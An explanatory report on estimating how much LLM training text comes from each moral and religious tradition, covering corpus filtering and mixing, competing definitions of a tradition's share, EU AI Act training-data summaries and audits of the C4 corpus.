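# Measuring how much of AI training text comes from each moral and religious tradition

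## What it means to count moral and religious traditions in training text

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a pretraining corpus from the tokens before it. The corpus is often trillions of tokens long, and most of it comes from the web, where Christians, Muslims, Buddhists, Confucians and utilitarians have published very different amounts. Several research groups have tried to estimate these differences. One reason is that models tend to reproduce the cultural values in their training data, as Hutchinson (2024) notes in *Modeling the Sacred*, a paper on the use of religious texts in language technology.

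These groups want to know a tradition's share, meaning the fraction of a corpus that belongs to one religious or secular body of moral teaching and practice. The share is hard to pin down because a corpus goes through many processing steps, each of which can change its make-up. People also use the word "share" for at least four quantities, which can differ severalfold for the same text.

### From web page to corpus

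The usual source of training text is Common Crawl, a non-profit's free public archive of web pages. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the archive at about 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month, and repeat a warning that it is not a representative sample of the web. A tradition's share of Common Crawl therefore depends on which sites the crawler visits, even before any developer processes the data.

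A crawled page is HTML, full of menus and footers, and the developer has to extract the readable text. Some developers use the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies, while others run their own tool over the raw HTML. *OpenWebMath* (2023), which describes a corpus of mathematical web pages, notes that these methods differ in how well they remove boilerplate. If a parish website has a Bible verse at the foot of every page, one tool might keep the verse hundreds of times while another drops it.

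After extracting the text, developers remove a large share of the documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these cuts for the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, repetitive pages, and every page that a language identifier did not recognise as English. This left 38.8 billion documents, a loss of 84.6%.

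Language identification alone can cause much of such a loss. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports that about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl passed an earlier English-only project's test for English, leaving 60% for all other languages together. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), 48% of documents remained after the first steps, and language identification caused most of the loss. An English-only corpus keeps what people wrote in English about Islam or Hinduism but loses what Muslims and Hindus wrote in Arabic, Urdu or Hindi.

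The next step is deduplication, which removes repeated text. For Olmo 3, the developers first deleted exact copies, which cut the web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and then near-copies, which cut it to 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more that occurred several times, keeping at least one occurrence. Scripture seems especially likely to be removed this way, because its wording is fixed and believers copy it. If a thousand sites host the same translation of the Quran, deduplication may leave only a few copies, while a thousand differently worded sermons on one chapter survive. But developers deduplicate in different ways. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token corpus whose makers deduplicated each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately, so an unchanged page that appears in many snapshots can remain in the corpus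 many times.

A quality filter then selects which of the remaining pages to train on. Olmo 3's developers trained a classifier to give high scores to pages that resemble a set of good examples, including chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions. Hymns and religious legal rulings look little like either, so religious pages may score lower, but this would have to be measured.

The last step is mixing, in which the developer sets how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Olmo 3's mixing method, divides the corpus into *m* domains, which may be sources (code, academic papers) or topics. Each domain *i* gets a weight *p*ᵢ, and the weights add up to one. Training on *R* tokens then draws *p*ᵢ × *R* tokens from domain *i*. Weights proportional to the size of each domain give the "natural distribution".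 Chen and colleagues instead train many small models on different mixes, fit a regression that predicts performance from the weights, and choose the weights with the best predicted results. They measure performance on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering, so the weight given to religious text depends on what helps with those tasks.

For Olmo 3's web text, this method sharply raised the weights of science and software topics. Because the weights add up to one, the combined weight of the other topics fell. The developers also varied the sampling within each topic. In one example in *Olmo 3*, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic by quality score and repeat the top 5% seven times. A share measured on raw Common Crawl may therefore differ noticeably from the share in the text used to train the model.

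### Four quantities under one name

Even once the corpus is final, the question of how much of it is Buddhist can be understood in several ways. It can mean text that belongs to the tradition, such as its scriptures, sermons and monastic rules. It can also mean text about Buddhism, whoever wrote it and whatever their attitude, everything that Buddhists wrote on any subject, or text that endorses Buddhist moral teaching. An invented corpus of ten documents shows how much the answers can differ.

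| Document | Tokens | Belongs to Buddhism | About Buddhism | By Buddhists | Endorses Buddhist teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourses of the Buddha, compiled and translated by monks | 40,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A monk's sermon on generosity | 4,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An encyclopedia article on Buddhist history | 6,000 | | yes | | |
| A news report on a dispute over a temple's land | 1,000 | | yes | | |
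| A Christian tract against Buddhism | 3,000 | | yes | | |
| A tourist guide to the temples of Kyoto | 2,000 | | yes | | |
| A Buddhist's blog post about noodles | 1,000 | | | yes | |
| A Buddhist engineer's manual for a water pump | 20,000 | | | yes | |
| A non-Buddhist counsellor's column that recommends the Buddhist precept on truthful speech | 1,000 | | | | yes |
| A football report | 2,000 | | | | |

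Of the documents in this corpus, 20% belong to Buddhism, 60% are about it, 40% are by Buddhists and 30% endorse Buddhist teaching. All four figures are correct, but a headline that called any one of them "the Buddhist share" would be misleading, even if defensible.

These ways of counting also differ in how easy they are to measure. Subject matter is the easiest because the words on the page usually reveal it, and a classifier that sorts pages by topic will group a Christian tract with a sermon. Identifying text that belongs to a tradition takes more knowledge, but a researcher can look for known scriptures and the websites of religious bodies. Authorship by adherents is nearly invisible, since nothing in a pump manual reveals the religion of the engineer who wrote it. Detecting endorsement requires a person or a model that reads well, because a page can be about a tradition without endorsing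 it.

Counting endorsement also requires a rule for teachings that several traditions share. The counsellor's column counts toward Buddhism because it presents truthful speech as a Buddhist precept. Counting every page that recommends honesty would raise the Buddhist figure considerably in a real corpus, but most of that text would be equally good evidence of Christian, Confucian or secular morality.

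### Choosing a unit

In the percentages above, a 40,000-token scripture counts the same as a 1,000-token news report. Counting tokens instead would change the percentages, and so would counting each time the model sees a document. For example, the developer might value reference material and show the model the encyclopedia article and the pump manual four times each, and everything else once.

| Meaning of "share" | Documents | Tokens | Tokens as repeated in training |
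|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to Buddhism | 20% | 55% | 28% |
| About Buddhism | 60% | 70% | 47% |
| By Buddhists | 40% | 81% | 79% |
| Endorses Buddhist teaching | 30% | 56% | 28% |

Even the order changes. Text about Buddhism leads by documents, and text by Buddhists leads by tokens, mostly thanks to a pump manual.

Real corpora show similar gaps. Academic PDFs make up about 1% of the documents in the pool from which Olmo 3's developers drew their training text, but about 10% of its tokens, because papers are long. Repeating a source also increases its share. A collection of mathematical web pages has 34.1 billion tokens in the pool and 152 billion in the final mix, raising its share of tokens from under 0.4% to 2.56%. By contrast, Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.69 billion tokens to 2.51 billion. If a tradition's texts are mainly in long books, or in a source that the developer repeats,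 a document count will understate their share of the training tokens.

Some audits count websites instead. That gives a rough idea of how many separate institutions appear in a corpus, but it gives more weight to a tradition whose congregations each run a small site than to one that publishes through a single large portal.

Document counts also depend on how they treat pages that contain only a little relevant text. Ilyankou and colleagues estimated that 18.7% of web documents in Common Crawl contain geographic information, counting any document with coordinates or a street address. They chose not to mark out the geographic text itself because the criteria would have become extremely complex. A similar count for religion would treat a news story that quotes one verse the same as a complete Bible. It would be a reasonable measure of how widely religious language is spread through the corpus,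 but a poor measure of how much religious text the model is trained on.

If the question is only what text a model is trained on, the right unit is the token, counted each time it appears in training. This count is the hardest to get because it requires the developer's final mix, not only the collection it was drawn from.

### Traditions that are hard to mark out

Buddhism was a fairly convenient example because it has a name that people use, recognisable scriptures and institutions with websites. The same is true of Judaism, Christianity and Islam, whose numbered chapters and verses make quotations easy to find. But even these traditions overlap. Hutchinson's table of major religions and their sacred texts lists the Old Testament under Christianity, Islam and Judaism. A researcher must either assign such a text to one religion, which is arbitrary, or give it several labels, in which case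 the shares can add up to more than 100%. Hutchinson also warns that treating religions as discrete entities may be misleading, because they vary by region and absorb local practices. Some estimates put the number of religions at several thousand, though scholars dispute these.

Secular traditions are harder to count. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, has classic authors but no scripture, and most utilitarian reasoning isn't labelled as such. A health economist who compares two treatments by the years of healthy life each one adds is reasoning in roughly this way, but the word "utilitarianism" very likely appears nowhere in the paper. A search for the word would find philosophy lectures and encyclopedia entries but miss the economist's paper. A broader search for any weighing of costs and benefits would wrongly include much of the business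 press.

Confucianism has a well-known canon, but much of its teaching about duties to parents and elders circulates as ordinary family advice. Traditions passed on mainly through speech and ritual, as many Indigenous religions are, may leave little web text, so a corpus may contain more of what missionaries and anthropologists wrote about them than of what their members said. A low count for any of these traditions may therefore mean either that it is rare in the corpus or that it is common but hard to recognise.

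### What to compare a share with

A religion's share of training text means little without a comparison, and the obvious one is its share of the world's population. The latest global figures come from Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, which was published in 2025 and draws on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers. In 2020, Christians were 28.8% of the world's population, Muslims 25.6%, people with no religious affiliation 24.2%, Hindus 14.9%, Buddhists 4.1%, followers of all other religions 2.2% and Jews 0.2%. Pew updated the dataset in February 2026, but 2020 is still its most recent year.

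These numbers are less precise than they look. Hutchinson uses earlier Pew estimates and lists 507 million Buddhists (about 6.4% of the world's population), while Pew's current estimate for the same year is 324 million (about 4.1%). Much of the gap probably comes from China, where Pew used to adjust its estimates upward because surveys there often miss people's religious identity. Pew now counts only those who claim a formal religious identity, about 10% of China's population. Hutchinson's table also lists 310 million followers of traditional Chinese religion, which is more people than Pew's entire "other religions" category, so Pew must now count most of them as unaffiliated.

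Pew's unaffiliated category includes atheists, agnostics and people who answer "nothing in particular", along with many people who hold some religious beliefs or keep some religious practices. Because the category is defined by a lack of religious affiliation, it can't be used to count utilitarians or secular humanists. No comparable count of people by moral philosophy seems to exist.

Affiliation is also a weak measure of how much a religion matters to people. Our World in Data's *Religion* (2026) notes that more than 80% of Danes identify with a religion, but only 5% say it is very important in their lives. An auditor who uses population as the benchmark counts everyone who identifies with a religion equally, regardless of how important it is to them.

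Giving every tradition an equal share would protect small ones, but the size of each share depends on who draws up the list. With Pew's six religious categories, each gets 16.7%. Splitting Christianity into Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox lowers each share to 12.5% but raises Christianity's total to 37.5%.

One could also ask whether a corpus reflects how much each tradition has published. No census of religious publishing exists, and Common Crawl cannot substitute for one because it is not a representative sample even of the web. The amount published also depends heavily on missionary effort. Hutchinson notes that the Bible exists in more than 2,000 languages and that Protestants in particular are committed to translating it into the languages people speak, whereas some religions privilege one language for their sacred texts. A single denomination can publish a great deal of text, as in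 a dataset from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website that has around 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages.

Suppose an audit finds that 10% of the religious text in a corpus is about Buddhism. That is nearly twice Buddhists' 5.4% share of the world's religiously affiliated people, but well below the roughly 17% Buddhism would have if six categories had equal shares. Nobody knows how it compares with Buddhism's share of published religious text.

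More data would help with that last figure, but the choice of comparison is a value judgement that data cannot settle. Comparing against population assumes that each person should count equally in the corpus, however much they write. Comparing against equal shares assumes that a tradition deserves to be represented because it is a distinct way of thinking about how to live, even if few people follow it. Comparing against published text suits a developer who wants the corpus to match the written record, including its inequalities. Auditors who call a tradition over- or under-represented have made one of these judgements and should state it next to the number.

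## What developers disclose: dataset documentation and the EU summary of training content

A model's developer knows where its training text came from, so an auditor can start with what the developer has published. Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting datasets since 2018, and since August 2025 EU law has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. None of these forms has a field for the share of text from each moral or religious tradition. They can still help if they identify websites, datasets and languages precisely enough for an auditor to count the text from each tradition.

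### Datasheets and data statements

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer by hand about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how others should use it. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet that lists its operating characteristics and recommended uses.

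Religion comes up in a privacy question, where creators state whether the dataset might reveal sensitive data such as people's racial origins, religious beliefs or political opinions. For any large web corpus the answer is yes, because people write about their faith on blogs and forums. The answer would be the same whether religious text made up 0.1% of the corpus or 10%.

Other datasheet questions are more relevant to moral and religious traditions. Creators should describe any subpopulations that the dataset identifies and give their distribution. The datasheet's examples are age and gender, but a creator could also answer for religion. If the dataset is a sample, creators should say whether it represents the larger set and how they checked. Full answers for a web corpus would cover much of what someone auditing its coverage of traditions wants to know. But Gebru and colleagues say that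 a datasheet is not meant as proof of a dataset's composition. It records what the creators know or believe, and they may never have counted the religious text.

Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a similar document for language data. In it, the dataset's creators explain why they chose the texts, identify the language variety with a standard tag, and describe the people who produced the language. Wenink's summary, *Data Statements for NLP*, lists age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status among the details to record about speakers. These do not include religion, but a creator could add it. The document would then give the share of text produced by a tradition's adherents, which is the hardest of the four shares to measure. Collecting this information is feasible for forty recorded interviews but not for billions of pages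 written by strangers.

The current data statement form, in McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), has a section for documenting source datasets. This matters because developers often build a corpus from older ones, and later users usually can't recover information that the first compiler didn't record.

### Tracing datasets back to their sources

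The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has tried to recover some of this lost information. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 4,000 public datasets, about 3,700 of them text. AI researchers traced each dataset by hand through code repositories, websites and papers, and recorded its sources, languages, licences and creators. They assigned each creator organisation to the country of its headquarters.

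Organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets that hold 93% of the text tokens, while organisations in Africa and South America made datasets that hold less than 0.2%. Longpre and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.92 for the creators of text datasets, which had not changed significantly since 2013. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every country contributed equally to 1 if a single country contributed everything. The number of languages had grown a great deal since 2013, but most new datasets were still in one language, so the distribution across languages stayed about as unequal as before.

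The text datasets in this audit are for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The audit classifies each dataset by the country of the organisation that released it, not of the people who wrote the text. If a university in Boston compiled a collection of Arabic rulings on Islamic law, the audit would count it as American. The 93% therefore does not measure the share of Western or Christian text in pretraining corpora.

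Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supply over one trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens in these datasets, so much of what the datasets contain about religion is probably description by outsiders or by mixed groups of editors. The main findings do not separate out religious publishers, so readers can't tell from them how much text came from churches, mosques or temples.

### Websites that withdraw consent

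Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and many have added AI crawlers to it. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a separate audit of about 14,000 web domains by the Data Provenance Initiative, tracked the spread of these restrictions. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4, an English corpus filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, and about 28% of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources. The headline results again do not report figures for religious publishers.

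Withdrawals could still change the balance between traditions, by an amount that depends on how each one publishes. Suppose one denomination keeps 90% of its text on a single portal, while another spreads the same amount evenly over a thousand parish sites. If each site owner independently has a one-in-four chance of blocking crawlers, the second denomination will almost certainly lose about a quarter of its text. The first will probably lose very little, but it has a one-in-four chance of losing nearly everything.

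The effect also depends on whether developers remove pages they collected before a site opted out. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did this for sites that had blocked at least one common AI crawler by January 2025, removing their pages from every crawl since 2013. If a religious publisher opted out in 2024, its earlier pages were therefore removed from the corpus too. The OSAI Index (2025), which tracks how open AI models are, links to the developers' published lists of blocked domains. An auditor could search these lists for religious publishers and compare their opt-out rate with that of other groups, such as newspapers.

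### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The form has no field for a breakdown by subject, probably because copyright holders have little use for one. They mainly need to know whether a developer used a particular site or dataset.

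The form has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies the model, ticks a size band for each type of data, gives a general description of the content, and describes its languages. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, material the provider crawled, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. In the third, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

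The most valuable field for an audit of traditions lists domain names that the provider crawled. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as a list of the websites that supplied the most data, and *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future, gives the cut-off as the top 10% of domain names. An auditor could count the religious sites on such a list, as others have done for C4, but the count would be skewed because a cut-off by size keeps the big scripture portals and drops most parish and temple websites. The field also covers only what the provider crawled itself. If a provider took a church's website from Common Crawl, it would report Common Crawl as a public dataset, and the church's website would not appear in the summary.

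The rules for modified models leave another gap. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that significantly modifies an existing model reports only the training content it used for the modification. If the original developer has published nothing, most of the text used to train the new model remains undocumented.

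The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and models released before the duty began have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. In it, Microsoft's answer to whether it trained on public data was that it follows the laws on personal information.

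Enforcement led to many more summaries. Five days after it began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab's running index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, should have one. It also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance and that fines are possible.

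### What an auditor can compute from three summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describe closed models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. The summary for Apertus 1.5 describes a model whose developers also release the training data. The table lists the entries most relevant to counting traditions.

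| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Multilingual", no shares | "Multilingual", no shares | Over 1,000 languages, no shares |
| Large public text datasets | Common Crawl, no version | None named | Six named, with links |
| Sites crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Crawlers used, no details |
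| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Grok, subject to opt-outs | None |

The size entry for the two closed models is only a lower bound. Maynard, who compares these summaries on his blog, points out that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters all fall into the same top band.

The language entries are no better. Some auditors use languages as a rough proxy for traditions, which requires a percentage for each language. OpenAI and xAI give no percentages, and both describe their languages in exactly the same sentence, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of other languages. The identical wording makes it unlikely that either company based its description on measurements of its own corpus.

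Their descriptions of crawled sites are also nearly the same. Both list research repositories, patent and technical material, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals". A diocesan website might belong under community sites, and a Tamil devotional site under regional portals, but the companies could have written the same list if they had excluded every religious site. Anthropic (2026) similarly lists kinds of site for Claude Opus 5 and adds that the crawl included top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net. Many churches use .org, but the domain doesn't identify religious sites because charities, sports clubs and software projects use it too.

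OpenAI does name Common Crawl, but it doesn't disclose what share of the training text Common Crawl supplied. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of Common Crawl's text is religious and that OpenAI's filters don't change this. Religious text from Common Crawl would then make up 0.9% of the corpus if Common Crawl supplied 90% of the training text, and 0.1% if it supplied 10%. An auditor can't narrow this ninefold range, which also excludes religious text from OpenAI's own crawler, its partners and its users.

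OpenAI also reports using synthetic text to add to domains and languages where specialised training data is scarce. This could further weaken the language proxy, because more Yoruba in the corpus need not mean more text by Yoruba speakers if a model wrote some of it.

An auditor can learn much more about the training data for Apertus, though not from the summary alone. The Swiss National AI Institute gives no breakdown by religion or subject, and no token count for each language or dataset. It says the amount of text in each language follows that language's natural frequency on the web, and it links to the datasets, including FineWeb2 for multilingual web pages and a collection of legal texts. A fuller list is on GitHub. An auditor can download these datasets, run a topic classifier over them, search for verses of the Quran, or count religious sites where the data still includes page addresses.

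The developers have also published their filtering code, so an auditor could measure religious text before and after each step. With a closed model, an auditor would have to guess at the effects of filtering. For example, two of the large Apertus text datasets consist of pages or PDFs selected as educational. Comparing them with the unselected pool would show whether that selection favours encyclopedia articles about Hinduism over devotional writing by Hindus. In July 2026, however, the published code for text covered only the first version of Apertus, and the code for version 1.5 was "soon to come".

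The grades these summaries receive hardly reflect the difference. AI Accountability Lab's August assessment, *Apertus v1.5* (2026), gave Apertus a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness because the developers had ticked the box for crawlers but left out the details. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* gives a C and a D+ to a summary that describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl. The lab's index now gives Apertus a B+ and an A+. These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone could use the summary to count religious text.

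### The case for secrecy

Developers have commercial and legal reasons to disclose little. They compete partly on how they choose and mix data, and xAI's summary refers to a "data recipe". Naming sites can also invite lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *How to train your GPAI model*, describes developers as increasingly reluctant to disclose their data while rightsholders press for more transparency. The AI Act gives developers some support. As Blankvoort and colleagues report, its recitals call for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and the Commission, in its notice, weighs business confidentiality against the interests of outsiders.

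Open Future replies that publishing the lists of top domains would give away little, because they would be almost the same for every provider. This seems right for the largest sites, which every developer knows about, but less convincing for a site that only one company thought to crawl or paid to use. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* stresses the harm to everyone else, since privacy watchdogs can't assess whether a company trained on sensitive data and researchers struggle to understand what went into the models. The fear of lawsuits is a weak reason for leaving the summary vague, because one of its purposes is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

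Apertus shows that a developer can release nearly everything, but a public research project has less to lose from imitation than a company does. The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for the mixing weights because they are expensive to work out, but they are also the information auditors need most.

A developer could avoid much of this conflict by running a topic classifier over its final training mix and publishing only the percentage of religious text, perhaps split by religion. Competitors would learn very little from that figure about the rest of the mix. The developer could report it in the EU form's existing optional comment fields. SpeakLeash, the group behind the Polish model Bielik, used one of these fields to report that its data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

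## The C4 corpus: counting religious websites and host countries

The summaries from OpenAI and xAI do not name any crawled websites, but anyone can get the full list for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers built C4 from a 2019 crawl and used it to train their T5 model, and Meta later used it for LLaMA. It is small and old by current standards, but it is one of the few corpora in which anyone has counted religious websites.

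A team led by the Allen Institute for AI audited C4, examining where its pages came from and what its filters had removed. In a second audit two years later, The Washington Post used the institute's data to rank C4's websites by size, including the religious ones.

### Recovering the sources

Google published the code for building C4 but not the text, and running the code costs thousands of dollars. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus and put it online. Each of its 365 million documents is the text of one web page, stored with the page's address, so the researchers could count the tokens from each website.

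The largest source was Google's patent site. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, the New York Times, Al Jazeera, several open-access science publishers and the document-sharing site Scribd.

Dodge and colleagues also list the rules Google used to clean the text. The code deletes any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. It then drops pages with fewer than five sentences and pages to which a language detector assigns less than a 99% probability of being in English. These rules ignore subject matter, but they could still affect some religious texts more than others. A hymn would lose every line that ends in a comma or has no end punctuation. A mosque's page of prayer times would probably be removed entirely, while a sermon in ordinary prose would survive.

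### Where the servers are

To estimate which countries the text came from, Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of them. For the countries with the next-largest English-speaking populations, the researchers reported the number of pages relative to the American count. These figures are easy to misread as shares of C4, so the table converts them to shares.

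| Country | Pages relative to the US | Approximate share of C4 pages | Approximate pages in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 51.3% | 89,800 |
| India | 3.4% | 1.7% | 3,050 |
| Philippines | 0.1% | 0.05% | 90 |
| Pakistan | 0.06% | 0.03% | 54 |
| Nigeria | 0.03% | 0.015% | 27 |

Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers, but only about 27 pages in the sample, or 0.015%, came from Nigerian servers. Nigerians may have written a larger share of C4 than that, because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, many site owners rent space in data centres abroad, and internet providers keep copies of a site in several countries. The website of a church in Lagos with an American hosting company would count as American. Google's patent site, the largest website in C4, includes thousands of machine-translated patents from Japan, China and South Korea, and the inventors' countries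 can't be identified from the server's location.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, repeated the test on 100,000 pages from each of five corpora, including C4. They again found that most pages were on American servers and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. Because the second test used the same method, it confirms where the servers are but can't correct for sites hosted outside their home country. Even a perfect count of Nigerian pages would not show how many came from Christians and how many from Muslims.

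Site owners' descriptions of themselves would be better evidence of a site's tradition than its host country. *AboutMe* (2024) describes a dataset of English websites that pairs each site's "about" page with another of its pages. A parish or a Buddhist centre would normally say what it is on its "about" page, wherever its server is. The method misses sites without an "about" page and authors who write on someone else's site.

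### What the word blocklist removed

One of C4's filters drops every page that contains a word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep them out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs and obscenities. Dodge and colleagues built a second version of C4 without this filter, so the filter's effect is easy to measure.

| Text | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
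|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 500 |
| C4 with the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 430 |
| Removed by the blocklist | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The blocklist removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, presumably because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. This can affect moral and religious writing, some of which is very long. For example, the filter removes a minister's entire book on marriage if it is posted as one page and uses the word "sex" once.

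Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law and politics, infant care and religion. The blocklist therefore removed some religious text, and an auditor could find out how much by running the same count on both versions of C4.

The researchers then tested whether the blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mention particular groups. They searched for 22 kinds of identity term, including words for Christians, Muslims and Jews but none for Hindus, Buddhists or atheists. Terms for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither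 offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. This is one of the subjects that religious and secular writers argue about most openly, so the blocklist probably removed moral arguments from both sides.

The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity to label each page by its most likely variety of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. In the final corpus, 97.8% of documents were labelled White-aligned English and 0.07% African American English.

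A model trained on tweets may misjudge sermons and essays, and many Black authors write in standard English, so these labels can't be used to measure how much of C4 Black authors wrote. Still, removal on this scale could change whose writing represents a tradition without much changing the tradition's total. If the filter dropped 42% of the testimonies that Black churchgoers wrote in African American English, Christianity's share of C4 would hardly change, but a smaller part of the Christian text would come from Black churchgoers.

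### Sentiment around "Jewish" and "Arab"

Dodge and colleagues also looked at the words that surround two identity terms. They first tested UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had built from T5, which was trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that each required a choice between two ethnic groups. In one question, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the model must choose which was a bad driver, although the text doesn't give the answer. The model's choices favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0%.

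The researchers then looked for a similar gap in the training text. They collected every paragraph in C4 that contained either word and counted its positive and negative words, using a list of words scored for sentiment. In paragraphs with "Jewish", 73.2% of the scored words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points is in the same direction as the model's bias.

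The gap depends heavily on the word list, and it shrank to 2.0 and 1.4 points with two other lists. It also varied by source. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles but vanished in Al Jazeera articles, where only about 43% of the scored words were positive around either term. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that C4's text caused the model's bias.

This test is only weak evidence about religion. "Arab" is an ethnic term, and most Muslims are not Arabs, while "Jewish" can refer to a religion, a people or both. The counts also don't measure what the writers thought of either group. For example, a Holocaust memorial page would contain many negative words but no hostility to Jews.

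Tests that use the names of religions have the same problem. Elazar and colleagues found mostly neutral or weakly positive sentiment around these names across several corpora. *The Pile* (2021), which describes another early corpus, reports that "Buddhist" had the highest sentiment of five terms and "Muslim" the lowest. It also notes that "religious" often appears near "atheist", and explains that this reflects the conversations in which people use the word "atheist" rather than describing atheists.

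Some mentions of religious groups may come from dating sites. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that in a newer corpus, "dating" is strongly associated with "Jewish", "Christian" and "Muslim" but hardly at all with "atheist". A count of every page with the word "Christian" would therefore probably include a good deal of advertising for Christian dating sites.

### The Washington Post's ranking

In April 2023, The Washington Post published *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart*, with a search tool that let readers look up any site in C4. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, two of the newspaper's journalists explain how they did the analysis. The Allen Institute first gave them a list of the 1,000 largest sites, which they planned to sort by hand. Those sites held only 8% of C4's tokens, so the journalists asked for the rest and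 received a list of 15.7 million sites.

The journalists merged the mobile and language versions of each site and ranked the sites by number of tokens. They took subject categories from Similarweb, a web analytics company, which could categorize about 10 million of the sites. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, *We're Washington Post reporters who analyzed Google's C4 data set*, they say that Similarweb's categories were too narrow for their purpose and that they spent a lot of time regrouping them. The categories in the published article are therefore partly the Post's own.

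The Post put religious sites under "community", a category that made up about 5% of the content it could categorise. Of the 20 largest religious sites, 14 were Christian, two were Jewish, one was Muslim and three were none of these.

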